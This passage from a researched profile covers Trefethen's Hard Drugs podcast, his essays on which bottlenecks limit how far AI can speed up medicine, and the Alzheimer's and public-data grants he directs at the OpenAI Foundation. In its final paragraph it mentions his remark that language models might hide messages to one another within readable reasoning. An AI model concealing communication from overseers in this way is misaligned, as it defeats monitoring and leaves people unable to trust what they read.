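He also wanted somebody to study Open Philanthropy. Philanthropists hear little criticism, and he joked that only a couple of people could get mad at him. He valued the detailed critiques on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as cost-effectively as possible. He invited outsiders to search the grants database for what his team was missing, and said he might one day write about the team's biomedical decisions himself. The database lists only the grants the team made, so a critic would also need to know which proposals it turned down,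 and why.

### Hard Drugs

Trefethen and Saloni Dattani write and present *Hard Drugs*, a podcast about how to speed up medical innovation and get the results to the people who need them most. Works in Progress, the magazine where Dattani works, announced the launch in *New podcasts* in June 2025 and produced the show in association with Open Philanthropy. The year before, on Hear This Idea, Trefethen had recommended her articles on science and global health.

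The first episode of *Hard Drugs* was about lenacapavir, a new HIV drug that the presenters thought might help end the epidemic. Most episodes follow one medicine or technique from the laboratory to the patient. The December 2025 episode on the hepatitis B vaccine, the first vaccine to prevent a type of cancer, started with how scientists traced odd outbreaks of jaundice to a virus. Other episodes have covered siRNA, which can stop cells from making a harmful protein, and why a new drug costs about a billion dollars to develop. Dattani and Trefethen have also discussed AI tools for designing proteins, which could be used to develop a Strep A vaccine.

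Trefethen continued the podcast after leaving the job he held when it began and moving to the OpenAI Foundation. On 27 May 2026, he and Dattani released an interview with Katharine Collins about inventing the R21 malaria vaccine. As his career changed, Coefficient Giving replaced Open Philanthropy in the show's credits, and by mid-2026 its website credited only Works in Progress.

Collins had been Trefethen's colleague, and Trefethen's team had funded both R21 and work on Strep A. He knows these subjects well partly because he funded them, but these ties also give him reasons to want listeners to find them promising.

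## What he thinks AI can do for medicine, and the grants he now directs

In a 2025 blog essay, *What does AI progress mean for medical progress?*, written while he was still at Open Philanthropy, Trefethen argued that over the next five to ten years AI was neither overhyped nor about to solve everything. His view was more cautious than that of friends in San Francisco, where he lives, who often tell him that AI will soon find ways to prevent most illness. He went through ten bottlenecks, meaning steps that limit the pace of medical progress even when other steps speed up, and expected several of them to persist. Drug developers would still need safety data from patients, and complicated treatments would still be hard to manufacture and deliver. Research would continue to favour rich countries, public health would remain short of money, and some people would still distrust medicine.

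He also wrote two companion posts, *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure* and *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure*. The titles are compatible, since AI could help a great deal without producing a sudden cure. A year later he was running a programme that depends on the second post's claim.

He discussed the same subject at length in *Will AI solve medicine?*, a 2025 episode of Hard Drugs. He and Dattani began with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so".

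### Two worldviews

Trefethen described two groups of people who rarely understand each other. Optimists about AI think the facts about the human body are there to be discovered, and that science mainly lacks enough brilliant people to do it. In their view, AI companies might soon supply hundreds of millions of artificial researchers that can reason and debate with one another. People could ask them for the smallest set of experiments that would show how to prevent disease, and then run those experiments. A few years later, a patient would step into a booth, give blood and a DNA sample, and leave with a list of seven pills to take every day for the next year.

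He said that practising scientists and drug developers more often think human biology is too complicated and too poorly understood for this. It is hard even to measure a living brain or heart without harming the patient. Computing has become steadily cheaper (Moore's law), while developing a drug has become steadily more expensive (Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards). These sceptics think AI might help with discovery, but that the main obstacles come later, in toxic side effects, expensive trials, manufacturing and health systems.

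Trefethen agreed in part with each side. Both presenters concluded that AI would not cure all disease in a decade, but Dattani was less sure how much it would help. Trefethen said he was probably more optimistic than the average scientist. He thought some fields might advance in sudden jumps, as the study of proteins had, and that large numbers of AIs working as researchers might make progress that nobody could predict, because no such system had existed before.

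### Cheap drugs and smaller trials

One of his main hopes was that AI would find new uses for old drugs. Dattani gave the example of xanomeline, which researchers tested against Alzheimer's in the 1990s. It did little for memory but seemed to reduce hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers shelved it. Other researchers later combined it with trospium, which blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain, and US regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024.

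Whenever an idea like this appears, Trefethen wonders why nobody had it earlier. An AI system that had read enough case reports and doctors' notes might have spotted the pattern, if privacy rules had allowed it to see them. He also liked repurposing because most of the drugs are small molecules, simple chemicals that factories can make for pennies, so a discovery could reach people who will never be able to afford gene therapy. Dattani was more cautious, arguing that few people with a given disease take a given drug, so the records will often include too few cases to show anything, and that most of the ideas AI suggests will fail in the laboratory or in patients.

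Trefethen also expected better drugs to need smaller trials. He gave the example of Gleevec, a cancer drug that worked so well in its phase 2 trial that the US regulator authorised it before the phase 3 results arrived. In a hypothetical trial where 20% of patients on a placebo get worse within a year, investigators need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that lowers the figure to 15%. If the drug lowers it to 4%, they need only about 60 in each group. If AI designed drugs that worked much better, trials could therefore be smaller without any change in how investigators run them.

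He also had some hope for biomarkers, measurements such as blood protein levels that reveal a disease or track its course. AI might combine dozens of weak signals from one blood sample into a useful early warning. Researchers would then have to check that the pattern held in new patients and that a drug which changed the marker also changed the disease. Dattani pointed out that scientists are still not certain whether amyloid plaques in the brain cause Alzheimer's disease.

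### The case for one-year trials

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects far more from AI than Trefethen does. In November 2026 he forecast that major diseases would be relics in under a decade, which would require much faster trials. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that most clinical trials fail because the drug does not work, Amodei replied that trials of better-designed drugs might take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, called this idea common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier.

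Amodei's argument is close to Trefethen's point about Gleevec, and it works well for treatments with large, quick effects. It is much weaker for safety, because making a treatment more effective does not reduce the number of people needed to find a rare side effect. Dattani gave the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that she said affected about one in 100,000 people who received an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. The trials of those vaccines were among the largest ever, with 30,000 or more participants. Even if all 30,000 had received the vaccine, the chance of seeing at least one case would have been only about 26%.

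Some harms also take years to appear. Trefethen worried most about preventive drugs that healthy people take every day. A patient with a fatal disease may accept serious risks, but a healthy person will want much stronger evidence of safety. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's, for example, might cause bleeding in the brain after two years. He doubted that he would advise an older relative to take such a drug before anyone had taken it for five years. An AI system that could reliably predict the harm would solve the problem, but developers would need years of patient data to show that it was reliable. Trefethen was not certain about any of this. Someone he respected "very highly" had read his essay and told him that he was far too conservative, and that safety data would be less of an obstacle than he thought.

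Trials also struggle to find volunteers, a problem that better drugs would only partly solve. By his figures, about 5% of Americans have ever taken part in a clinical trial. He had considered volunteering for one himself, but it clashed with work. Open Philanthropy had funded Alzheimer's trials that required spinal fluid, and the painful procedure put people off. Some trials therefore switch to a blood test, which gives less useful data. AI could help match patients to trials, but Trefethen thought people should remain free to refuse spinal fluid collection.

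### Making, delivering and paying for treatments

Trefethen considered the manufacture of small molecules a solved problem, but not that of antibodies. In 2024 he had hoped that antibodies would become cheap enough to protect African children from malaria. In the episode a year later he complained that, after 50 years of improvements, manufacturers still could not get below $10 a gram. He expected further savings to come from large investments in factories and years of small adjustments, which AI could do little to speed up. Treatments that a laboratory must make separately for each patient would be harder still.

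He also distinguished a high price from a high cost. A patented pill may have a high price, but it becomes cheap when the patent expires. A treatment like dialysis has a high cost, because somebody has to pay for the machine and the staff who watch over the patient, even if nobody makes a profit. He thought that if AI invents many treatments of that kind, countries will need larger economies to afford them.

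In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil took this argument much further. They wrote that the biggest barrier to medical progress was the small size of the world economy, and had little to do with medical research. This conclusion suits the business of their company, Mechanize, which wants to use AI to automate work in general. It is also hard to apply to the diseases that Trefethen had spent most of his career on. A malaria vaccine at $3.90 a dose needs someone to pay for the research and the doses, but it does not require a much richer world.

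Malaria also shows why forecasts should not count only discoveries. Scientists in China discovered the malaria drug artemisinin in the 1970s, and it is now cheap to make. Yet about 600,000 people still die of malaria every year, some because they live too far from a clinic and others because their pills are fake. Amodei's forecast can come true only if cures also reach people like these. That can happen quickly when a government decides to act. Trefethen's example was Egypt, where more than 10% of people once tested positive for hepatitis C. The country screened and treated people, and the rate fell close to zero within a few years.

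Trefethen thought AI systems might also work out how to fix health systems and markets, but that much of their advice would already be familiar. For example, they might tell governments to pay drug companies a yearly subscription for new antibiotics, as Britain already does, so that companies could earn money from drugs that doctors keep in reserve. He thought people should take such advice now instead of waiting for an AI system to repeat it.

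He called trust the "biggest wild card". Measles vaccines, for example, work very well, but some parents refuse them. He had no data, but guessed that chatbots had so far improved people's medical knowledge, because they usually give better answers than friends do, even though they sometimes make things up. He said this before he worked for a foundation linked to the maker of ChatGPT. Dattani broadly agreed, but wanted a trial to test how chatbots affect trust.

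### AI for Alzheimer's

At the OpenAI Foundation, Trefethen planned to split the first Alzheimer's grants, worth more than $100 million, among six research institutions. He chose the disease because it is both common and complicated. Death rates from heart disease, infections and some cancers have fallen at any given age, but those from Alzheimer's have not. Genes, inflammation, misfolded proteins and other causes seem to interact over decades, and he thought AI was well suited to combining so many kinds of evidence. He called the disease "a clear test of AI’s ability to change what is possible in human health".

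The programme has five lines of work. The most ambitious is a map of the causes of Alzheimer's, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation, is building with brain organoids, small clumps of human brain cells that grow in three dimensions. Researchers alter genes or conditions in the organoids, measure what happens, and use the results to train an AI model that helps them choose the next experiment. If the cycle works, it should show which causes are worth targeting with a drug.

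The Institute for Protein Design, led by David Baker, a former Open Philanthropy grantee, is designing molecules against those targets with neurologists at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Companies and universities have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in people since 2000, and nearly all failed or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen expects AI-designed molecules to do better over time, but only trials in patients can show whether they do, and these grants pay for laboratory work.

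Other grants support public data and work with the University of California, San Francisco, on better biomarkers. Checking whether a drug is affecting Alzheimer's is easier with a blood test than with a spinal tap, so the biomarker work could help with the recruitment problem Trefethen had seen at Open Philanthropy. Researchers could also add the test to trials of drugs for other diseases, such as heart disease, and learn about Alzheimer's at little extra cost.

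The last line of work has the least to do with AI. It covers treatments that no company has a reason to test, such as the cheap supplement lithium orotate and an off-patent shingles vaccine. Trefethen had used lithium as an example in the podcast. A phase 3 trial could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company that paid for it could not then charge a high price, because anyone can sell lithium. A foundation does not need to earn the money back, so this is a good use of its grants. But the evidence for lithium is thin. Bruce Yankner of Harvard, quoted in the announcement, hopes that results in mice will carry over to ageing people, but in the podcast Trefethen had asked "What the heck are they even showing you?" about mouse models of Alzheimer's.

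Organoids have a related weakness, because a clump of cells in a dish may not show what 70 years do to a brain. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* argued that the data AI needs on such diseases does not yet exist, and that researchers have to grow it "at the pace of natural aging". The Foundation's plan to expand existing long-term studies of patients answers this objection better than organoids do, because those studies have already collected some of the years of data needed.

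### Public Data for Health

The second programme supports more than $125 million in grants for datasets that researchers anywhere can use. In the announcement, Trefethen and Abhishaike Mahajan explained the programme by comparing medicine with mathematics, where AI had started to produce new knowledge. A week earlier, OpenAI had published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. People can check a proof without collecting new data, but Trefethen and Mahajan expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need new observations as well as more capable AI.

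OpenADMET, one of the projects, deals with what the body does to a drug. The last five letters stand for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. The team will measure these properties for many small molecules, publish the data for training AI models, and hold competitions in which entrants predict results they have not seen. The project follows the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind trained it on a public archive of known structures, and a competition called CASP tested it against other methods.

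Mahajan and Trefethen wrote that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because developers cannot predict how the body will absorb and distribute them. They probably overstate how many of these failures OpenADMET could prevent. If Patel is right that most trials fail because the drug does not work, many drugs reach the right place in the body without treating the disease. Better toxicity predictions would still be valuable, because safety was the step where Trefethen had the least hope for AI.

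CTD Commons grew out of a wish Trefethen described on a podcast in 2025, to see the decades of documents that drug companies hold on products that never reached the market. A Common Technical Document, or CTD, contains the main evidence on an experimental drug, including animal tests and manufacturing details. The project, led by Josh Morrison, who runs the clinical trial advocacy group 1Day Sooner, will try to acquire and publish these documents from failed or abandoned programmes, along with letters exchanged with the regulator. Companies own the files and may see little benefit in letting competitors read them, so those that have closed or given up on a disease are the most likely to agree.

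ABC7 reported that the University of North Carolina (UNC) is receiving $40 million. That is roughly a third of the programme's announced minimum. The money is for data on personalised cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to attack that patient's own tumour. Vaccine designers now read the tumour's genes and predict which abnormal fragments will appear on the surface of its cells, where the immune system can find them. UNC will measure the fragments directly in hundreds of tumours and test how strongly patients' immune systems react, which could show designers where their predictions go wrong.

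The data may well improve the vaccines, but it will not make them cheap, because a manufacturer has to make a different one for every patient. Trefethen had warned that this kind of treatment would remain expensive.

For future grants, Mahajan and Trefethen are looking for data that is "connected", "scarce" or "direct". Connected data follows a process through several levels of biology, while most datasets record only one, such as genes or symptoms. UNC's measurements are direct because they replace a prediction with an observation, and the files CTD Commons wants are scarce. A typical grant should meet one or two of the three criteria. Mahajan and Trefethen also want the data to be widely accessible, with protection for patients' privacy.

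### Hepatitis C and the remaining bottlenecks

The OpenAI Foundation's third health focus, high-burden diseases, is the closest of the three to Trefethen's earlier work. The Foundation's largest known grant for delivering an existing cure seems to have come from another part of the organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* reported the grant, which is meant to raise hepatitis C cure rates in the United States. Anna Makanju, the Foundation's head of civil society and philanthropy, spoke for it, saying that effective treatments exist but too many people do not receive them, and that AI could help local organisations close the gap. Trefethen had made the same point in the podcast, where he listed hepatitis C among the three health problems he most wanted countries to tackle.

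That one grant is about as large as the first round of Alzheimer's funding, so the Foundation as a whole does pay for delivery. But Trefethen's own two programmes mostly pay for discovery and data, the areas where he already expected AI to help most. The trials of off-patent treatments are the clearest exception. None of the projects named in the two announcements aims to make antibodies cheaper or build up research in Africa, though he had pointed out in the podcast that sub-Saharan Africa has 14% of the world's people but only 0.7% of its researchers. The institutions named in the announcements all appear to be American.

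The Foundation also has a conflict of interest. Its wealth depends largely on OpenAI's success, so it benefits if people believe AI can cure diseases. It also chose the disease it calls a test of AI. Trefethen said that outside scientists had reviewed the initial strategy and that some experiments would fail. Publishing the data offers better protection than either assurance, because OpenAI's critics and competitors can use it too. It would also help if the Foundation said in advance what result would count as failing the test.

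Trefethen does not appear to have published an essay on the dangers of AI itself. He mentioned them in passing in the podcast, saying it was "so lovely from an AI safety point of view" that language models reason in English, which people can read. He added that the models might be hiding messages to one another in the text.
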